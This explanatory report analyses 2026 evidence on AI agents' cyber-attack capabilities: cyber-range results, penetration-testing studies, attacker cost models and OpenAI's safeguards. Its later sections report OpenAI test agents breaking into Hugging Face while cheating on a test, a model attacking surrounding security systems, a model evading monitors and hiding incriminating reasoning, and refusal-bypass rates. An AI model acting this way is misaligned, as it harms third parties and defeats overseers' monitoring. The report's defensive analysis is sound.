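AISI's best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising or testing attacks). It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four separate parts. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this requires reconnaissance, exploits, stolen credentials, lateral movement and reverse engineering (figuring out how an unfamiliar program works).

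The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Each step is a checkpoint on the way to the database, and an agent may need many commands to pass one. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the path as largely sequential, so an agent that gets stuck at one checkpoint generally can't earn credit for later ones. An agent that stops at step 16 has passed half the checkpoints without stealing the database, and it has not necessarily done half the work.

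Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The scaffold condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can continue for that long. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so testers using a smaller budget would have concluded that none of the models could finish it.

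The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, there is no defensive software, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the database, while a real network may have no usable route from the attacker's first machine to the data.

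### From 16 steps to complete runs

AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and later tests added newer and cheaper models.

| Model | Average steps reached, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
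| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open model) | 11 | Not given |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last three rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

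Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it passed in April. Its seven failed runs reached about step 18 on average, only slightly further than Opus 4.6.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and failed steps could not be retried, an agent that passed each step 96.3 percent of the time would finish three runs in ten. At 98.4 percent, it would finish six.

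Ten runs are also too few to rank models with similar scores. A model with a true completion rate of 50 percent would finish three or fewer of its ten runs about 17 percent of the time and six or more about 38 percent. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance. The rise from no complete runs by any model to several by many models is much harder to explain by chance.

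AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so a model can become more dangerous without a new release.

Kimi K3 provides the most direct evidence on whether such attacks need better exploits. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 and then published the files others need to run it on their own computers. UK AISI and CAISI found that it could not produce an exploit that ran code of its choice for any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 on average. It nevertheless finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. An agent can evidently cross a weakly defended network without being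 able to write difficult exploits, though one success is thin evidence that it can do so reliably.

Open models seem to be further behind closed models on networks than on individual tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on short, self-contained tasks. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Kimi K3 then slightly exceeded Opus 4.6's average, about five months after Opus 4.6 was released.

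Price is unlikely to deter attackers. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, and most of its attacks failed.

### What the doubling times measure

AISI bases its best-known figures for the pace of progress on its "narrow" tasks, which are self-contained problems such as exploiting a weakness in a website or working out what a program does. It leaves out the ranges, where agents attack whole networks, because it has only two.

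AISI measures or estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it would be expected to complete 80 percent of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

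AISI interprets the shorter doubling time as an acceleration. The estimate is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI's ability to do software work, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for programming tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

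The doubling time also depends on how many tokens the model can use. AISI limited each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, but an attacker using stolen AI keys has little reason to stop there. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60 percent steeper. The same adjustment to the February estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, but that number is only a rough guide because the two calculations cover different periods.

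The narrow tasks are becoming too easy to measure further progress. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Few of the timings were for the longest tasks. The latest models' time horizons are therefore uncertain, mainly because they could be much higher than estimated.

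These tasks test finding and exploiting weaknesses more than linking the stages of an attack. The doubling times are therefore better evidence of how quickly AI is acquiring the skills to write better exploits than of how well it can coordinate an intrusion.

### Whether planning or execution held agents back

An agent that stalls halfway through a range may lack a technical skill or may have lost track of what it was trying to do. AISI acknowledges that the number of steps does not show which failure occurred. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) examined the question by comparing agents' logs with solutions the researchers had prepared.

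The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. One imitated the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company from which attackers stole data in 2017. An attack counted as successful if the agent obtained an important file or took control of an important machine. The best existing system, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose and wrote every command itself, succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks.

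The system's logs contained both planning and execution failures. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 percent of the system's commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as attempts to exploit services that had no vulnerability. It incorrectly carried out 6 to 41 percent of the relevant tasks it chose. Execution mistakes could also ruin the plan, because an agent that failed to enter one machine never discovered the machines behind it. Long, unsorted output from earlier commands probably also made the plan harder to track.

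Singer and colleagues then built their own scaffold, Incalmo, in which the language model chooses among a few broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Conventional software carries out the task with known exploits, while other programs keep a record of the network and suggest possible routes through it. With Incalmo, the same model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. The successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each. A smaller, cheaper Claude model also succeeded in most of the networks.

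Poor execution was a serious limit, since Incalmo worked badly when language models carried out the tasks in place of conventional software. But Incalmo also made planning easier by reducing the number of choices and suggesting routes, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from better execution rather than better planning. The language model's own contribution was probably important too. Caldera, an automated attack program from MITRE that does not use a language model, mostly failed on the ten networks where the researchers tried it, although it could choose from more than a thousand actions.

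The result strongly supports the coordination claim under the conditions of the test. Neither the model nor the available vulnerabilities changed, but better organisation and reliable use of existing exploits raised the number of successful attacks from 3 to 37. However, every network contained known weaknesses that led to something valuable, and Incalmo would not have helped against a company without them. The same people also designed both the networks and Incalmo.

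AISI's later tests suggest that newer models need less of this help. Its agents in The Last Ones used a fairly simple scaffold, with no separate software to plan routes, and the best still finished most of their runs.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. A simulated network would have contained only what its designers thought to include. The researchers recruited ten professional penetration testers, people whom organisations pay to look for ways into their systems. Each tester received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours of working time.

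The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, compared the professionals with several existing agents and with their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, and another component checks whether their findings are relevant and reproducible. Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and potential harm.

The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. Of its 11 findings, 9 were valid. Its rank does not depend much on how the researchers combined the points, since it came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The other version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, and 6 of its 11 findings were valid.

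This was a strong result for models from mid-2025, but the comparison was small. The researchers ran each version once and acknowledge that they had too few participants for reliable statistical tests. They also designed both the agent and the scoring. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and the professionals might have done better with more time, but ARTEMIS might have too, since it can keep working without a break.

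The agents saved less money than the widely quoted figure of $18 an hour suggests, because that figure is for the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues calculate for an average American penetration tester. Neither of the agents' figures includes the cost of the people who watched them throughout the test in case they damaged something, though criminals may not bother with such supervision. At $60 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $1,200, so the savings were probably larger by 2026, at least with models that could finish the attack.

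How the agent was organised again made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's Codex, and none inside a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. But on a benchmark of separate hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored about the same in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, 48.6 and 45.9 percent. ARTEMIS therefore seems to have helped the model use what it already knew across a large network, rather than adding hacking knowledge. Part of the advantage came from running for longer, since Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours.

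ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once. When a scan found something interesting, it sent a sub-agent to investigate, with an average of almost three working in parallel and a maximum of eight. One professional noticed a vulnerable server, moved on and never went back to it. But the best professionals were more likely to use a first success to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on. In one case it reported minor faults in a remote-control product but missed a critical vulnerability in it that eight of the ten professionals found.

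Some of ARTEMIS's errors resembled those in the 2025 espionage campaign. It reported successful logins when the logins had failed and the server had returned it to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. But working without a screen was occasionally an advantage. ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose login page would not open in modern browsers, while the professionals who came across it gave up.

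Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each of them at least once, and the researchers concluded that it had struggled more with recognising where to look than with technical execution. This differs from Singer and colleagues' finding, but the evidence is thin. ARTEMIS found one of the vulnerabilities with a small hint and missed it with a larger one, so chance played a part. The tasks also differed, because ARTEMIS could earn points for separate findings, while an agent in Singer's networks had to get a whole series of actions right to earn anything.

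Incalmo found nothing in the live network. It stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid set of tasks. That structure worked in 37 of 40 simulated networks but seems to have been a handicap in a network its designers had not anticipated. High scores on a range are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do in an unfamiliar real network, especially when the same people designed the scaffold and the range.

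### Most of a network in a week

Researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions tested how far an AI agent using a freely available model could spread through a virtual company network. The agent identified weaknesses, planned its own attacks and took control of nearly 70 percent of the computers and servers within about a week, according to a Nikkei Asia article relayed by the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The free model is the most important part of this result because no AI company can monitor or ban an attacker who runs one on private machines.

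The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret. It measures how widely the agent spread, whereas The Last Ones measures whether an agent reaches one valuable target. An intruder could control 70 percent of a company's computers without reaching its customer database, or reach the database through a single administrator's account. The figure also depends on the network's size and how well it was protected, neither of which Business Standard reports. Taking over 70 percent in a week would mean five machines a day in a network of 50 and 100 a day in a network of 1,000.

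A week is slow compared with CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, but the agent may have made its first move within minutes. A defender would still have had days to notice it spreading.

### Many victims, resale and active defenders

All these tests measure what agents achieve in one network at a time. The coordination claim depends more on how many networks one person can attack in a week using agents. Suchit Karnik of the technology company RAH Infotech told Business Standard that the immediate threat is one operator supervising several agents across many targets. None of the tests reproduces that situation or records how much operator time each victim would take. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR counted about 700 of some 1,200 agents as participants.

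Success rates from a single cyber range cannot fill this gap. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the same network. At that rate, an attacker who tried 500 weakly defended networks would enter about 50, although any one company would probably escape. But Kimi K3 might succeed occasionally against most networks, or regularly against a few and never against the rest. Researchers would have to test it on many different networks to find out.

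The tests also leave out the trade in access. An agent's task ends when it reaches the data or reports a vulnerability. A broker would still have to estimate what the access is worth, keep it working until a buyer appears, and explain the network to that buyer. ARTEMIS provides some indirect evidence that agents could help with the explanation. It regularly summarises its progress, clears its working memory and continues from the summary, so an agent can resume an intrusion from written notes. A better test would stop one agent halfway, give its notes to a different agent and measure how much time the hand-off adds.

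Active defenders are probably the most important omission from these tests for judging the danger to well-protected organisations. The Last Ones has none, and Singer and colleagues did not model any. The university in the ARTEMIS study had a security team, but its members knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

Even modest defences could greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 3 percent chance that a defender would notice the agent and remove it. The agent would get through all 32 unnoticed only 38 percent of the time, and a model that now finishes six runs in ten would finish about two in ten. The real effect may be smaller, because an agent penalised for noise might learn to work more quietly, or larger, because an agent that tries hundreds of commands at one step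 gives defenders many chances to notice it.

AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It plans new ranges with software that detects intruders on individual machines, active monitoring, and defenders who respond during the attack.

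## When better exploits matter more than speed

Exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges measure different gains, and neither measures how many more victims an attacker could reach. A short calculation makes the gains comparable and shows when a better exploit is worth more to an attacker than saved time. Its numbers are invented, so it can't forecast anything.

### One team's working week

Suppose a criminal team has 200 working hours a week and spends 40 of them on each target. It can try five targets a week. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the team compromises an organisation every two weeks, or 0.5 a week:

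compromises per week = team hours ÷ human hours per target × chance of success

| Change | Attempts per week | Chance of success | Compromises per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Better exploits double the chance of success | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Agents cut human time to 8 hours per target | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both | 25 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Agents make a 10-hour reconnaissance stage ten times faster | 6.5 | 10% | 0.65 |

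Saving time produces more compromises here because the agents cut the hours fivefold, while better exploits only doubled the chance of success. Raising that chance from 10 to 50 percent would also give 2.5 compromises a week. Better exploits can improve results at most tenfold for a team that succeeds one time in ten, and at most twofold for a team that already succeeds half the time. Human hours, however, can keep falling until the only work left is making the decisions that people won't delegate.

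Near that point, small differences in the agents' share of the work matter a lot. Cutting 40 hours to 8 means agents do 80 percent of the work, the lower end of Anthropic's estimate for the 2025 espionage campaign. At 90 percent, the upper end, the team would need 4 hours per target and compromise five organisations a week instead of 2.5.

Speeding up a single stage helps much less. If reconnaissance takes 10 of the 40 hours and agents do it in one, the total falls to 31 hours and the team works 1.29 times as fast. Even instant reconnaissance would raise that only to 1.33, because the other 30 hours remain. A company's report that AI made one stage ten times faster can therefore be true without showing that attackers have many more victims. The coordination claim holds only if agents save time across most of the attack.

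### Victims that known methods cannot reach

Some organisations install every update, require strong proof of identity and expose little to the internet. If known methods never work against them, 500 attempts will fail just as five would. Suppose a new exploit raises the chance of success to 5 percent per attempt. The original team now compromises an average of one of these organisations every four weeks, and a team with agents compromises 1.25 a week. The agents increase the number of victims fivefold, but only because the new exploit gives each attempt a chance of success.

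The formula leaves out the time needed to develop the exploit. Suppose that takes 400 hours. A spy targeting one ministry spends 400 hours on the exploit and 40 on the intrusion, so the exploit accounts for 91 percent of the labour. A criminal who uses the same exploit against 100 companies spends 4,000 hours on the intrusions, and the exploit's share drops to 9 percent. If agents then cut each intrusion to 8 hours, the share rises to 33 percent. Agents that handle intrusions well can make exploit development the next obstacle.

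Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine may have suffered from shortages of both skilled operators and good exploits. Just Security cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that the operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up their initial technical resources. The article presents this as evidence that a lack of skilled operators limits campaigns. But those resources presumably included tools and exploits prepared before the war, so a shortage of good ways to break into targets could also explain the decline.

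### The race against detection

The formula also leaves out the defenders. Suppose an intruder needs ten hours to get from the first machine to the customer database, and the victim's security team needs four hours to notice and remove the intruder. An AI agent succeeds only if it finishes in under four hours. Cutting the time further, to ten minutes, gains nothing more against this victim, although it may free the operator to attack someone else. If the victim then automates its response and needs only five minutes, the ten-minute attack fails. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, so a security team that needs hours to react may be too late to stop even intruders who don't use AI from spreading beyond the first machine.

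Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that agents can also undermine their own attacks by being noisy. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out 17,600 actions within four days, or about three a minute. Maschmeyer believes this volume of activity is why Hugging Face detected them so quickly.

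Even a small risk of detection per action adds up over thousands of actions. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody, an intruder who needs 500 actions goes unnoticed 95 percent of the time, while one who takes 17,600 goes unnoticed only 17 percent of the time.

Whether the noise matters depends on how many different victims would suit the attacker. In the original example, agents raised the number of attempts from 5 to 25 a week. The team still succeeds more often than before as long as its chance of success per attempt stays above 2 percent, so a criminal who would accept any of those victims can tolerate a lot of detection. A spy who needs access to one particular ministry gains nothing from attempts on 24 other targets, so any fall in the chance of success is a loss.

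Maschmeyer concludes more broadly that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. In his view, AI is weak at the creativity and deception that serious attacks depend on, but strong at the fast detection that defence depends on. Having a human guide the agents can prevent mistakes, but it slows the attack. He therefore expects state-sponsored attackers to gain least. He also expects attackers to have the advantage for a while, because many organisations are slow to adopt new defences, but defenders to have it in the long run.

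His argument is stronger on noise than on the long run. The agents did get into Hugging Face. If the company noticed them almost at once, the four days of activity suggest that noticing intruders and removing them are separate problems, though some of the 17,600 actions may have come before the break-in. The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, so they are a poor guide to how agents would behave if a spy told them to avoid detection. Just Security describes one way they might do that, in which a small AI model on the victim's machine picks out the valuable files and sends only those, creating less suspicious traffic than copying everything.

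### Unequal targets and linked stages

Two assumptions behind the formula are false. It treats every target as equally vulnerable, and it treats the stages of an attack as independent.

If targets differ, a 10 percent success rate may mean that ten companies in every hundred are easy to enter and the other ninety are impossible. A team that uses agents to attack 25 companies a week will have tried all hundred within four weeks and compromised ten. A slower team, attacking five a week, will need 20 weeks to compromise the same ten. The agents let the fast team break in sooner, but it needs a new exploit to compromise any more of the hundred. In practice, new easy targets keep appearing, because researchers keep disclosing vulnerabilities and some organisations are always late with the fix. But if many attackers were fast, they would use up the easy targets sooner, which would make new exploits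 more valuable.

The stages of an attack also affect one another. Time saved on reconnaissance can allow a more thorough search, which may turn up a weak password and make the next stage more likely to succeed. A clumsy exploit may set off an alarm that causes later stages to fail. The formula assumes that the hours can fall while the chance of success stays the same, but agents usually change both.

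### Cheap attempts without expert skill

Contrary to Maschmeyer, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that agents don't have to be expert hackers to be dangerous, because criminals already accept frequent failure and profit from the few attempts that work. The formula supports this. If agents reduce the human time to one hour per target and succeed only once in 200 attempts, the team still compromises one organisation a week, twice its original result, even though its success rate is twenty times lower.

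The paper's conclusion follows almost automatically from its assumption that the attacker wants money, is short of staff and doesn't care who the victims are. False results and botched break-ins do such an attacker little harm.

However, failed attacks may harm the attacker more than the paper accounts for. A failed attack can reveal the attacker's servers and tools, and security companies share these traces with their other customers, so one failure can make attacks on other targets less likely to succeed. Extra break-ins are also worth little to groups like FortiBleed's operators, who already have more access than they can turn into money.

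The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different victims. Maschmeyer is mostly writing about states pursuing a particular aim against a capable opponent. He agrees that small and medium-sized companies are probably the most attractive targets for attackers with AI.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for one answer about which side AI will help. Several of the arguments correspond to parts of the calculation. Attackers need only one success, which favours making many low-effort attempts. They also have to get through every defence, so one missing exploit can stop them. Attacks take time, which helps defenders, but agents reduce that benefit. Defenders can also watch their own networks, which makes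 noise risky for attackers. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance than which side has the advantage. Based on the calculation, that shift could go in different directions for a clinic and a central bank.

### The costly stages of real attacks

The benefit from AI also depends on where attackers spend their effort. A Google DeepMind team tried to measure this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the speed and scale of attacks. These correspond roughly to the exploit claim and the coordination claim.

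Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. Ten security experts at Google then estimated the cost of each stage of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed that a Google specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. The researchers counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

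Weaponisation, the preparation of the attack's tools, made up 36 percent of the cost on average. Reconnaissance made up 19 percent, and achieving the attacker's final aim, such as theft or sabotage, made up 18 percent. The other four stages made up less than 10 percent each.

If AI made weaponisation free, these attacks would cost 36 percent less, and an attacker with a fixed budget could carry out about 1.6 times as many. Free reconnaissance would allow 1.2 times as many. Weaponisation is therefore the best single stage to automate, but automating any one stage would save far less than the fivefold reduction in the first example. To match that reduction, AI would have to eliminate nearly all the work in the four most expensive stages.

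The figures describe exceptional attacks. The experts also estimated the cost of repeating each attack only once. A criminal who attacks 100 companies can reuse the same tools, so weaponisation would take a much smaller share of the cost and the work on each victim a larger one. The 36 percent for weaponisation also covers malware and other preparations as well as exploit writing. Each estimate came from one or two people at the same company, with some later feedback from a colleague.

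Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private hacking challenges. It solved 11, and they concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' "speed and scale". That conclusion was reasonable in March 2025, when the model succeeded at only 6 percent of exploitation tasks, but we can infer little from it about models that can write exploits for browsers and operating systems.

Gemini's highest success rate, 40 percent, was on tasks that involved avoiding detection or hiding the attacker's identity. This doesn't fit well with Maschmeyer's view that AI is bad at deception. The tasks were isolated puzzles, though, so an agent could pass them and still be detected in a real network. Rodriguez and colleagues also suspect the tasks were easier partly because they needed fewer long sequences of exact commands.

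The method should remain useful after the scores are out of date. The paper compares its list of attack chains to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. By testing each new model on the expensive stages, researchers could track how far AI has lowered the cost of an attack.

### Defences against exploits and against speed

An organisation that worries most about AI-written exploits should shorten the time its software stays vulnerable. Suppose attackers have a working exploit five days after a fix appears. A company that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 25 days, and one that takes three days is not exposed. If AI gives attackers the exploit in one day, the slow company's exposure grows from 25 days to 29, while the fast company's grows from zero to two. Faster exploit writing thus removes much of the protection that organisations used to get from installing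 fixes quickly.

Installing fixes can't stop a zero-day, so defenders also have to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing are trying to do this, and OpenAI has a similar programme. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI released a specialised model to a few vetted customers in November 2026. The company's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. They also sent 304 critical findings to the developers of Linux, with proposed fixes. These are OpenAI's own figures, but Mozilla has begun to release fixes for Firefox.

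The most effective step against fast attacks by familiar methods is to make stolen and guessed passwords useless. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as a physical key that won't work on a fake website. Requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped most of the break-ins in the FortiGate campaign that AWS reported, no matter how many firewalls the attackers' software could try.

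The next step is to limit what each account can reach. If a receptionist's password opens only the booking system, an agent that steals it has little to explore, so its speed hardly matters. Automated containment goes further and cuts off a machine or suspends an account as soon as it behaves suspiciously. This is the most direct defense against an agent trying to finish before it is detected, because a person who has to read an alert first may act too late.

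Automated containment sometimes acts on false alarms. If a company has 10,000 laptops and the software wrongly isolates one in a thousand each day, ten employees a day can't work. In a hospital, one mistake could be dangerous. Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages, because a criminal can tolerate tool failures that a hospital can't.

Containment and limits on access also help against new exploits, because they restrict what an intruder can do after breaking in. An organisation that doesn't know which use of AI will hurt it more therefore has good reason to spend on them. Installing updates promptly also helps against both uses, since many fast attacks rely on known vulnerabilities.

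Koch adds that organisations should consider whether a vulnerability combines easily with others, as well as how severe it is alone. His example is Copy Fail, a 2026 Linux vulnerability that lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. An exploit for it becomes far more useful if agents make ordinary accounts easy to steal. Considered alone, Copy Fail may look less urgent than a flaw in a public website, because nobody can use it from outside.

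Once an organisation can stop attacks that use stolen passwords and old vulnerabilities, an attacker's success depends on new exploits. Large banks may already be close to that point. Many small companies are far from it, and they are the least able to survive a breach. In a European survey that Koch cites, 57 percent of small and medium-sized businesses said a serious security problem would probably bankrupt them or force them to close. For them, tested backups may be worth more than trying to respond faster than an agent can attack. Just Security urges governments and philanthropists to pay for tools that such defenders can use, because the market is unlikely to supply them.

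### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

AI developers face the same choice between the two dangers when they decide which models need extra protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for dangerous capabilities, covers both. It sets two levels for cybersecurity, and a model can reach either level in two ways.

| Level | Exploit route | Operations route | Main harm that OpenAI expects |
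|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| Critical | Finds zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits, with no human help | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal | A catastrophe caused by a single attacker, for example through military or industrial systems |

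As the last column shows, OpenAI associates the High level with the volume of attacks and the Critical level with their novelty, although each level includes both exploits and operations. Ranking novelty above volume makes sense because the company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No AI-assisted campaign reported so far is known to have come near that. A wave of ransomware against small companies might do a great deal of harm without ever reaching the threshold.

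Because either route is enough, outsiders can't tell from a rating alone what a model can do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High after finding in tests that it could discover vulnerabilities and write parts of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

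OpenAI's evidence for the rating was mostly about exploits. Besides Astra's benchmark scores and browser escape, it included a set of vulnerabilities that Astra combined to take full control of an operating system. OpenAI's description of the result also matches the exploit route. The rating is therefore good evidence for the exploit claim, but it doesn't establish that Astra can take over a well-defended company's network.

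GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that found the Firefox vulnerabilities, also received its Critical rating by the exploit route, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The article gives its ExploitGym score as 48.5 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its 2025 framework, so the levels may change. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

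### Which safeguards address which danger

An attacker who gets an exploit from a model can reuse it without asking again, so refusals have to work nearly every time. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get around refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts give OpenAI a reason to look at the account. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

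An intruder who relies on an agent needs the model at every stage, so the company that provides it has many chances to notice the attack and can interrupt it by cutting off the account. But each step may look like ordinary system administration. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* makes this objection to safeguards that judge one request or answer at a time. OpenAI's monitoring of high-risk users can now cover more of the context around each request. This kind of monitoring suits intrusions better than exploits, though an attacker with stolen AI keys can switch accounts.

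A defender testing a vulnerability and a criminal planning to use it may want the same exploit code, so who is asking often matters more than what they ask for. OpenAI therefore restricts its models' strongest abilities to approved users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers, one for most defenders and one for authorised work on exploits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects the restrictions to prevent some legitimate defensive work. According to Maschmeyer, safeguards on Anthropic's models also blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the intrusion during the July attack, and the company had to use Chinese open models instead.

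OpenAI also has to prevent its agents from attacking others without being told to. Refusing users' requests doesn't prevent such attacks, so the company relies on isolated test systems, restricted network access, training and software that can stop an agent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard exploit tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The Insider reports that OpenAI had disconnected its strongest models from the internet when it resumed training them in October after a second pause.

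The software that monitors the agents has become less dependable in one respect. It relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, so it may be safer even though it is harder to monitor. Isolating the agents has the advantage of not relying on their written reasoning.

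None of these safeguards affects an attacker who runs an open model on private machines. Judging by Kimi K3's test results, open models in the summer of 2026 were more useful to such an attacker for intrusions than for exploits. Restrictions on commercial models therefore do more to keep advanced exploits from criminals than to slow ordinary attacks, but only until open models catch up.
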